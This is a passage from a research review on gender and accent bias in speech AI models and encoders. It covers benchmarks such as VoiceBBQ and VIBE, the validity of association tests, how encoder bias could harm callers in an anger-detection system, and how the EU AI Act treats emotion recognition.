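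They then lowered the highest voices step by step towards the pitch of the lowest. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose female-stereotyped adjectives for 61% of these voices before the change and 47% after it, the same share as for naturally low voices.

This shows that changing the sound alone can change the answers, but the close match partly results from the method. The reported figure comes from the step that best matched the low voices, which on average was about 81% of the way down. The software also shifted all frequencies together, so the resonances of the voice moved with its pitch. Pitch is evidently not the only cue, because Qwen3-Omni still identified 66% of the speakers correctly when Al Ali and colleagues set all voices to the same pitch.

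### Stereotypes and valence

Unlike SpEAT, these scores do not measure pleasant and unpleasant associations. The adjectives for women include "warm" and "weak", and those for men include "cold" and "strong". The log odds ratio rises when a model calls women warm and men cold, which gives women the more pleasant word, but it also rises when a model calls women weak and men strong, which gives men the more pleasant word.

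The same mixture appears when the models write freely. Holtermann and colleagues played them recordings of a man and a woman saying the same thing and asked for a short profile of each speaker. Gemini 2.5 Pro used "engaging" and "collaborative" much more often for women, and "authoritative" and "analytical" much more often for men. All four words are compliments, so a valence test might not detect this difference in the kind of competence described.

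A literature search found no study that asks a speech language model to choose between pleasant and unpleasant words for matched voices. The closest studies use text. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), models rate the writers of tweets in Standard American English and African American English, with tweets of the same meaning shown either one at a time or in direct comparison. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) uses lists of positive and negative words, but in that experiment the models link them to words that usually occur in pleasant or unpleasant contexts, not to social groups.

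A valence version for speech would need few changes, since the recordings and the formula could stay the same. Listeners would still have to rate the clips, as with the embedding tests, to rule out real differences in tone.

### When the question is about someone else

*VoiceBBQ* (Choi, Oh and colleagues, 2025) builds on BBQ, a text benchmark in which a model reads a short story about people from different social groups and answers a question about them by choosing from three options. Only some stories contain the answer. For the rest, the right choice is "unknown", and naming one of the people may reveal a stereotype.

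The team used 16 synthetic voices to read each of 58,492 stories aloud, with four voices for each combination of male or female and American or British. The question and the answer options stayed in writing. The speaker only narrates the story, so a fair model should give the same answer whoever reads it.

Choi and colleagues tested LLaMA-Omni and Qwen2-Audio. When the story contained the answer, changing the narrator's gender shifted LLaMA-Omni's bias score by 4.0 percentage points for stories about gender and 5.3 for stories about social class. For Qwen2-Audio, both shifts were 0.1 points or less. They conclude that LLaMA-Omni is sensitive to the voice and Qwen2-Audio largely is not.

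Their significance tests are hard to interpret. The results are labelled as chi-square statistics, which would normally be significant from about 3.8 upwards, yet values such as 139 are not marked as significant. The numbers may instead be counts of changed answers. The shifts in the bias score are easier to interpret, although they have no error margins.

The results seem to contradict those of Holtermann and colleagues, who found a clear bias in Qwen2-Audio and none in "Llama-Omni". The LLaMA-Omni results do not conflict, however, because Holtermann's team tested a different model, the 14-billion-parameter successor LLaMA-Omni2.

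Both studies tested Qwen2-Audio, so the task is the more likely explanation for the different results. The model seems to use the voice when the question is about the speaker, but not when it is about people in a story. Synthetic speech is a less convincing explanation, because a separate classifier recognized the intended gender in 96.5% of the VoiceBBQ recordings.

Choi and colleagues attribute the difference to the models' design. They argue that LLaMA-Omni's fixed speech encoder lets details of the voice reach the language model, while Qwen2-Audio's encoder learned to suppress them during training. But when they first described the models, they expected joint training to let more of the voice through. Comparing two models isn't enough to determine which explanation is right.

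The spoken words can also influence a model's answer more than the voice does. Liu, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Voice or Stereotype?*, wrote first-person passages on topics stereotypically associated with men, with women or with neither. They had male and female synthetic voices read the passages in English, Spanish and Mandarin, and asked five models for the speaker's gender. The worst model was wrong in 90% of cases when the topic's stereotype did not match the voice, compared with 2% when it did. Forced-choice tests deliberately use neutral sentences, so the voice has as much influence in them as it is likely to have. The topic may matter more in an ordinary conversation.

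### Free answers instead of fixed choices

Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *VIBE*, object to forced choice because people rarely ask these models to choose between two words, and because researchers have to guess the stereotypes in advance when they write the options. Liu and colleagues report that multiple-choice benchmarks do not generalize well across voices and formats. *Do Bias Benchmarks Generalise?* (2025) examines the same question for gender bias.

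VIBE gives 12 models five open-ended tasks, such as recommending hobbies to the speaker or writing a story for them. A separate language model extracts attributes from each answer, for instance the hobbies or the main character's occupation. A person checked 2,280 extracted attributes and agreed with 97.2% of them.

The score, from 0 to 100, measures how much the distribution of these attributes differs between groups. With two groups, it is the percentage of one group's answers that would have to change for the distributions to match. For example, if a model recommends yoga to 30% of women and 10% of men, hiking to 10% of women and 30% of men, and everything else equally often, the score is 20.

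The recordings come from real people. For gender, 91 actors read the same 12 sentences in six emotional tones. For accent, 406 native speakers of six languages read the English paragraph of the Speech Accent Archive.

| Task | Gender, average of 12 models | Gender, Qwen2-Audio | Accent, average of 12 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommend hobbies | 14.0 | 16.6 | 12.3 |
| Write a story | 12.1 | 38.0 | 9.9 |
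| Profile a luxury shopper | 10.6 | 21.7 | 11.7 |
| Write a casting memo | 6.1 | 5.2 | 8.3 |
| Review a job candidate | 1.9 | 3.8 | 2.3 |

The results for Qwen2-Audio support the idea that the task explains the conflict between the earlier studies. The same model has a score of 38 for stories and less than 4 for job candidates. (The story prompt also requires the model to state the character's gender, so some of the difference in occupations may follow from that choice.)

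The highest score in the study is 46, for the hobbies that a model called DeSTA recommended to women and men. By the study's own formula, more than half of the recommendations still overlap, although Lin and colleagues describe the two distributions as barely overlapping. The differences matched common stereotypes, with more cooking and yoga for women and more hiking and martial arts for men. The score would be just as high if the stereotypes were reversed, so examples like these are needed to show which way the differences run.

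The evidence for a difference by gender is much stronger than for one by accent, although the averages look similar. Of the 60 combinations of model and task, 53 show a significant difference by gender and 19 by accent. The accent test has fewer recordings, spread over six groups, and small samples produce some difference by chance. This significance test is stricter than Holtermann's because it reassigns whole speakers to groups, which takes into account that answers to the same voice are related.

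A low score is harder to interpret than a high one. Most models described nearly every job candidate as moderately competent and worth average pay. A model that gives every candidate the same answer cannot favour anyone, but this is little evidence of how it would respond to a more informative interview.

VIBE also found significant gender differences on all five tasks for Voxtral-Mini, while the larger Voxtral-Small showed none in the forced-choice test. The results could differ because of model size, the tasks, or the emotional speech that only VIBE used. If the male and female actors expressed emotions differently, a model could be responding to their tone. Repeating the forced-choice test on Voxtral-Mini would show whether the model or the task is responsible.

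### Accents and the quality of advice

In another kind of test, researchers do not ask the model about the speaker. Bokkahalli Satish, Minixhofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Voice Behind the Words*, asked three models for help with everyday problems, such as negotiating a salary or requesting a refund. They wrote 40 questions and produced each one in six English accents, in a male and a female voice, and with and without hesitations. This made 960 recordings and, with three models, 2,880 answers.

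To keep the wording identical, the researchers used voice cloning, in which software imitates a real speaker's voice from a sample. A language model then rated the helpfulness of each answer from 1 to 5, with no information about whose voice had asked the question. These ratings did not differ significantly by accent (p = 0.33). When the model compared answers in pairs, however, those given to Eastern European voices lost 192 times and won 142, a significant difference (p = 0.007).

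Human judges saw a clearer difference. Eighteen people read sets of four answers and picked the most and least helpful. They preferred the answers given to US voices over those given to Eastern European and Chinese voices, and both differences were significant. The weaker answers were mostly shorter and more generic, but rarely rude. Nearly all of them came from the two models other than Qwen3-Omni.

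The main weakness is that each combination of accent and gender has only one cloned voice. The Eastern European woman's voice has the lowest average rating, 3.15, but this could reflect her individual voice or how the software copied it. It is also unclear how much of each accent survived the cloning. In 180 attempts to name the accent, the models were right 35 times, where guessing would give 30, and they answered "Mainstream US English" 171 times. The speech recognizer Whisper made almost the same number of errors on all six accents. The team takes this as reassurance that misheard words do not explain the results, but it could also mean that cloning had made the accents rather mild.

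In a companion study, *From Seeing it to Experiencing it*, Bokkahalli Satish, Teleki and colleagues (2026) used the same questions, voice samples and models, but replaced the ratings with automatic measures. For one model, LFM2-Audio, the choice of measure changed which of two speakers appeared to receive better service. The model stayed closer to the topic when answering the Eastern European woman than the Eastern European man, but its answers to her were 18 words shorter on average.

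VIBE avoids relying on a single voice. It repeated the accent test on a second collection, with 24 speakers and different sentences, and the ranking of the 12 models was similar (a correlation of 0.76). Sensitivity to accent therefore seems to depend partly on the model. Confirming a disadvantage for Eastern European speakers in particular would still require many real speakers of each accent asking for the same advice.

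### Newer models

A literature search found no test of this kind on a speech language model released in the second half of 2026. The most recent closed models with related results are OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 and Google's gemini-3.1-flash-live. In *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity*, Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026) tested both models with 120 texts, 24 synthetic voices and four speaking styles.

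Both models understood some accents less well. They correctly answered about 94% to 95% of questions about a spoken text when the voice was General American, and 88% to 90% when it had a Mandarin accent. After subtracting random variation, changing only the voice altered the two models' answers 23% and 19% as much as changing the text did. The models evidently still respond to the voice, but this measure does not show whether their answers followed a stereotype or became less pleasant. A single speech synthesizer produced all the voices, so some of the differences could be peculiar to it.

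### Does "implicit" fit these tests?

Researchers often call word-choice tests of language models "implicit", by analogy with the IAT. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues, 2026) checked this analogy by giving such a test to people. Straattaal is a variety of Dutch common among young people in cities, with many words from migrants' languages, such as "doekoe" for money. The study used written words, but its argument also applies to tests with voices.

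In an ordinary IAT, 83 participants strongly associated Straattaal words with names typical of people with a migration background (a mean D of 0.99). In an untimed task, seven language models then received two names, one typical of people with a migration background and one not, and assigned each word on a list to one of the names. On a scale from −1 to 1, their scores ranged from 0.05 for Qwen3-30B to 0.87 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

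Finally, 40 people did the same word task. They scored 0.84 on average, and in 100 of the 160 completed tests they assigned every word according to the stereotype. Naming the two categories in the instructions made no difference, which suggests participants had already noticed them. Oldenhof and colleagues conclude that people sorted the words deliberately. They consider the task indirect because it does not ask for an opinion about a group, but they think it measures explicit attitudes because people have time to think about their answers.

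The scores on the word task did not correlate significantly with the participants' openly stated views. This result fits the conclusion above less well, because two measures of explicit attitudes should correlate. However, most scores were so close to the maximum that there was little variation to correlate.

For models, the word task and direct ratings correlated at 0.58, while for people the IAT and direct ratings correlated at only 0.19. Oldenhof and colleagues suggest that a model draws on the same learned associations however it is asked. The two figures are not quite comparable, since the first describes differences between models and instructions and the second describes differences between individuals. Still, the data can be explained without assuming that the models have a separate implicit attitude.

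The term "implicit" fits even less well when a model hears a voice and must choose between words. The model is asked directly to judge which word best describes the speaker, and only the speaker's group is left unmentioned. The hobby recommendations in VIBE are less direct, and the requests for advice in the accent study are the least direct, because the speaker's identity has no bearing on them. "Indirect" describes these tests better, since it refers to how researchers ask and makes no claim about automatic thought.

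Reasoning models may make the distinction more useful, because they can work through a question before they answer. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* reports that reasoning reduces some biases in text. Al Ali and colleagues switched reasoning off, so their results do not show whether it would also reduce bias in judgements about voices.

GPT-4o Audio's answers are the closest parallel to a gap between stated and unstated attitudes. When Holtermann and colleagues asked it to identify speakers' gender, it refused every time, yet it chose the female-stereotyped occupation for 45% of the lowest-pitched voices and 51.5% of the highest-pitched.

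## What a score can and cannot show about harm

An association score describes the associations in an encoder. Whether those associations harm people depends partly on things that no test of the encoder can measure, such as what a company does with a system's output.

### Two kinds of harm

In their 2026 survey, Lin and colleagues sort the problems of speech technology into allocative and representational harms. An allocative harm occurs when a system unfairly denies some people a resource, service or opportunity. A representational harm occurs when a system stereotypes, demeans or erases a group and so damages its standing in society.

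Their examples of allocative harm include voice assistants that often fail for people who stutter, and automated job interview scoring that relies on less accurate transcripts for second-language speakers. Voices also change with age and illness, so a bank's voice check can lock customers out of their own accounts. Medical dictation software makes more errors with accented speech, and can record the wrong drug or dose.

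Examples of representational harm include voice assistants that companies gave female voices by default and scripted to be helpful, and gender recognition software that allows only two answers. A single fault can do both kinds of harm. For example, software that treats every long pause as the end of a turn cuts off people who stutter, which denies them the service and treats their way of speaking as a deviation from the norm.

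None of the survey's examples of allocative harm involves a pleasant or unpleasant association. Most come from recognition errors, which often affect different groups. Pleasant or unpleasant associations are more relevant to systems that judge how a person sounds, such as emotion recognizers.

### Can an association nobody sees be a harm?

One view is that an encoder's associations can be harmful in themselves. Blodgett and colleagues (2020), who reviewed 146 papers on bias in language technology, argue that representational harms matter in their own right, and not only when they lead to allocative ones. Their argument could easily be extended to say that an encoder that places old voices near misery demeans old people even if nobody examines its embeddings. The philosopher Rima Basu similarly argues that a person's racist belief can wrong someone even if the believer never acts on it.

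The opposite view is that an encoder has no beliefs, and that a similarity between lists of numbers is not a claim about old people until someone interprets or uses it. The survey's definition of representational harm supports this view, since it concerns how society perceives and values a group, which a hidden vector cannot affect. One of the survey's fairness criteria, output association equality, also applies only to a system's output. It requires a property such as sentiment or toxicity to have nearly the same average for every group. A system could meet this criterion even if its encoder had a high d.

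The second view seems more convincing for SpEAT, because "unpleasant" here means resembling an actor's sad or angry voice, which isn't an insult in itself. An encoder that placed a group's voices near the spoken word "murder" would be a harder case. Either way, a hidden association can be a risk, and a developer can have good reason to deal with it before it has hurt anyone.

### From a score to a caller

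Suppose an insurance company wants to detect anger in calls to its call centre. It chooses an encoder with a d of 0.6 for US over Korean accents and trains an anger detector on top of it. The conclusion that this score means harm for callers with a Korean accent rests on five premises:

1. The score measures a prejudice and not just the sound of the voices.
2. The association survives the training of the detector.
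3. It changes which calls the detector flags as angry.
4. Someone uses the flags to make a decision.
5. The decision leaves someone worse off.

The argument depends on all five premises being true. If each had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five were true would be about 33%.

To show that the encoder absorbed a prejudice, listeners' ratings of tone and control tests on simple acoustic measurements and background noise would have to rule out other explanations. But the detector can harm callers even if the encoder merely confused two sounds, because a calm caller whose careful pronunciation resembles angry speech gets the same flag either way. The cause matters for calling the encoder prejudiced and for choosing a remedy, but an argument about harm can rest on the weaker premise that the detector is wrong more often about one group.

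The company could test whether the associations carry over to a detector by building detectors on several encoders with high and low scores and running them all on matched, neutral recordings. Published studies of emotion recognition have conflicting results on this question. SpEAT's unpleasant recordings also include sad speech as well as angry speech. If Korean-accented voices are closer to the unpleasant set because they resemble sad speech, an anger detector might not flag them more often.

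Testing for changed outputs requires real calls and the threshold the company uses. Clean studio recordings are a poor substitute because telephone compression can itself affect groups differently. Lin and colleagues cite evidence that it degrades women's speech more than men's.

A small shift can matter a great deal when flags are rare. Suppose the detector's anger scores follow a bell curve, and the company sets the threshold so that the detector flags 5% of calm callers and 80% of angry ones. If a Korean accent raises every score by 0.3 standard deviations, and 10% of callers in each group are angry, the results per 1,000 callers are:

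| | US accent | Korean accent |
|---|---|---|
| Angry callers flagged, out of 100 | 80 | 87 |
| Calm callers flagged, out of 900 | 45 | 80 |
| Share of flagged callers who are angry | 64% | 52% |

The number of calm callers with a flag nearly doubles, although the two groups' scores overlap almost completely.

A flag does nothing if the agents ignore it. To check whether the flags affect agents' decisions, the company could hide them in a random half of calls and compare how agents treat callers with and without them.

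Who is worse off depends on how the system is used. The European Commission describes call-centre systems that detect anger and transfer the caller to a human agent. There, the 35 additional calm callers flagged in the table reach a person sooner, while angry callers whose voices sound pleasant enough to escape a flag are worse off because they stay with the machine. If the company instead uses the flags to refuse goodwill payments, the callers with a Korean accent are worse off.

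The same software could score the staff. If a friendliness score affected bonuses, an agent whose accent lowered the score would lose money. To show that the software caused the harm, the company would have to compare the software with the method it would otherwise use, such as having supervisors rate calls by ear. Supervisors may have accent biases of their own, and these could be larger or smaller than the software's.

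### Why a score near zero does not clear a system

The detector can treat callers unfairly even if its encoder has a d of zero. The bias may enter later, through the recordings used to train the detector, the people who labelled them or the choice of threshold. In the experiments on Mandarin podcasts, an emotion recognizer with no pre-trained encoder had one of the larger gender gaps.

Differences in spread can also lead to harm. SpEAT compares averages, but a threshold picks out extreme scores. Suppose calm callers in two groups have the same average anger score, but the scores of one group vary 30% more. A threshold that flags 5% of calm callers in the less varied group flags about 10% in the other. This could realistically happen, because encoders scatter the speech sounds of children, African American speakers and non-native speakers more widely.

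A score also applies only to the groups, recordings and kind of association tested. A model that shows little difference in valence between women and men could still have a bias against older women, or show stereotypes about competence like those in the answers of speech language models.

### The same dispute about people

Psychologists have argued for years over whether IAT scores predict how people behave. A meta-analysis by Greenwald and colleagues (2009) combined 122 research reports and found an average correlation of 0.27 between IAT scores and people's behaviour, judgements or physiological reactions. The correlation was lower, at 0.24, for behaviour between Black and White people, but the IAT still predicted this behaviour better than questionnaires did.

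Oswald and colleagues (2013) found less favourable results in their meta-analysis of racial and ethnic discrimination. The average correlation was 0.15, and the IAT did no better than simple questionnaires. Greenwald's team had included only cases where they expected a relationship, while Oswald's team also included cases where there was no theoretical reason to expect one.

A correlation of 0.15 means that IAT scores account for about 2% of the variation in behaviour. If both follow a bell curve, about 55% of people with an above-average IAT score also discriminate more than average, compared with 45% of people with a below-average score. The test is therefore nearly useless for judging an individual.

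Defenders of the IAT accept that the correlations are small but argue that they still matter. Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek (2015) argue that even a correlation as small as the lower estimate could mean large effects on society, because a slight bias can affect many people at once or the same person repeatedly. A larger meta-analysis by Kurdi and colleagues (2019), covering 217 reports, gives them some support. It found that the correlation depended heavily on method. The correlation averaged 0.37 in the few studies that used a standard IAT, had a closely corresponding measure of behaviour and met several other criteria. It averaged 0.02 in studies that did poorly on all of these criteria. Similarly, in text models, WEAT predicted bias in coreference well only when both tests used the same words.

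A score that predicts behaviour may not measure a cause of it. Forscher and colleagues (2019) combined 492 studies, with more than 87,000 participants, that tried to change people's scores on implicit measures such as the IAT. The interventions could change scores, usually slightly, but their effects on behaviour were trivial, and the changes in scores did not explain the changes in behaviour. Defenders of implicit measures can reply that most of the studies used a single short session, which is a weak test of whether a lasting change in associations would affect behaviour.

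The argument about small effects fits software better than people. A person's bias may vary from day to day, but a detector applies the same shift to every call, so even a small shift adds up reliably. The work on changing scores is a warning for developers who prune or retrain an encoder until its d falls, since nobody has shown that this changes the output of a speech system. This is easier to test in software than in people, because a developer can run identical calls through the system before and after the change. The steering experiment on speech recognition came close to such a test, and the errors hardly changed.

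### What the score is a measure of

Social scientists call prejudice a construct, which means that researchers can't observe it directly and have to infer it from things they can observe. Jacobs and Wallach (2021) argue that many disputes about fairness in software are really about whether a measurement captures its construct. They borrow several kinds of validity from the social sciences, and four are especially useful for SpEAT.

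| Kind of validity | What it requires | Evidence for SpEAT |
|---|---|---|
| Convergent | Agreement with other measures of the same thing | Scores and predicted valence agree in 69% of tests, which may be no better than chance |
| Discriminant | No response to unrelated things | Doubtful for disability, where one group's recordings are noisier |
| Predictive | Scores that anticipate related outcomes | No consistent correlation with gender gaps in emotion recognition |
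| Consequential | Good results when people act on the score | Hardly studied; the pruning method that lowers all three scores also triples phoneme errors |

This is a weak record for a measure of prejudice. It matters less for the narrower claim about similarity to happy speech, which is nearly what the formula calculates. Wallach and colleagues (2025) recommend that researchers evaluating AI make this distinction explicit by first defining a broad idea such as "bias" precisely, and only then choosing an instrument to measure it.

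Blodgett and colleagues reviewed papers on bias and found that they were often vague about their motivation and often used methods that did not match it. They recommend that researchers state which system behaviours are harmful, how, to whom and why. "This detector flags calm callers over 60 twice as often as younger ones, and flagged callers wait longer" comes much closer to meeting that standard than "This encoder is biased against old people".

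The same problem affects the tests of finished systems, because their correct answers are usually human judgements. Lin and colleagues include a minimal condition for validity among their fairness criteria:

P(L | C, G = g) = P(L | C, G = g′)

Here C is the construct, L is the label that stands for it, and g and g′ are two groups. For the call centre, the condition means that equally angry callers must have the same chance of being labelled "angry", whatever their accent. If the people who labelled the training calls mistook careful non-native speech for angry speech, the detector could reproduce their labels perfectly, pass every accuracy test and still be unfair. Lin and colleagues add that the people affected should be able to challenge the choice of label even when accuracy is high.

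Equal averages may also not be the right goal. Suppose an automated menu often misunderstands callers with a Korean accent, so that 20% of them are angry when the detector hears them, compared with 10% of other callers. A detector that catches 80% of angry callers and wrongly flags 5% of calm ones in both groups will flag 200 of every 1,000 callers with a Korean accent and 125 of every 1,000 others. It meets the criterion called equalized odds, which requires equal error rates across groups, but violates demographic parity, which requires equal flag rates. Lin and colleagues explain that no informative detector can meet both criteria when the true rates differ.

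SpEAT is closer to demographic parity, because it treats any difference between the groups' averages as an association. This makes sense when the recordings have the same emotional tone. For ordinary calls, a d of zero might mean that the encoder missed real anger.

### The case for testing encoders anyway

One encoder can be the basis of many products, including ones its developers never planned. A company choosing among 16 encoders for ten products would have to train 160 systems to test every combination, but it would have only 16 encoders to test directly. The main version of SpEAT needs about 240 recordings per comparison and no training. The company can also run it before building a product, when switching encoders is still easy.

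SpEAT is easy to run, but it gives little help in choosing an encoder because it doesn't distinguish well between them. Most encoders favour the same groups, so a company that rejected every encoder with a positive score would have almost none left. Choosing the encoder with the lowest score isn't clearly better, since nobody has shown that this leads to a fairer product.

The scores are more useful for deciding what to test next. If an encoder places old voices further from happy speech than young voices, a company that builds an emotion recognizer on it has a specific reason to recruit older speakers for its tests. A false alarm then leads only to some additional testing. A low score should not exclude a group from testing, because a company that treats SpEAT as proof that a system is harmless risks missing a harmful one.

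### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act regulates emotion recognition according to its setting and purpose. It covers systems that infer emotions or intentions from biometric data, including voice. The Act bans such systems in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law.

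The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* treat tracking the anger of call-centre staff by voice as a banned use, but not tracking the anger of customers. The ban also covers recruitment and probation. An employer may use emotion recognition to train staff, but only if the results do not reach human resources or affect the person's assessment or promotion. Since a call contains both voices, a company that analyses customers would presumably have to exclude its staff's voices.

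Inferring emotion from written text falls outside the ban because text is not biometric data. By that logic, a company could look for anger in transcripts of its agents' words but not in their voices. Analyzing transcripts would avoid the associations that SpEAT measures, but not those in text models or the effects of transcription errors.

Since 2 August 2026, a company that uses emotion recognition on customers has had to tell them, even if it analyses the recordings later. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The company does not have to explain the purpose, so a caller may learn that software is analysing their voice but not whether being flagged will lead to a human agent or a refusal.

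Permitted emotion recognition also counts as high-risk, a category with stricter duties. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) cite serious concerns about the technology's scientific basis, because the expression of emotion varies across cultures and situations, and even within the same person. If these concerns are justified, removing every group association from an encoder would not be enough to make an anger detector reliable. According to the draft, AI companions could also count as high-risk if their developers intend them to infer emotions from a voice.

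The high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for this category, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. From then on, providers must have procedures to detect, prevent and correct biases that could affect safety or fundamental rights, or lead to illegal discrimination. The Act does not prescribe any particular measure of bias, such as an embedding test.

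The regulation also makes some of this testing easier. It allows developers and users of other AI systems and models to process sensitive personal data to look for serious biases, where this is strictly necessary and no other data would do. They must protect the data and delete it afterwards. The permission doesn't oblige anyone to run tests, but it matters for tests of race and disability because EU data protection law treats ethnic origin and health as sensitive categories, unlike age and gender.

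An encoder released for general use is not intended to recognize emotions, so the high-risk duties would normally begin with the company that turns it into an anger detector. That company may know little about the encoder's training audio, but it can measure which of its callers the detector flags and what happens to them.
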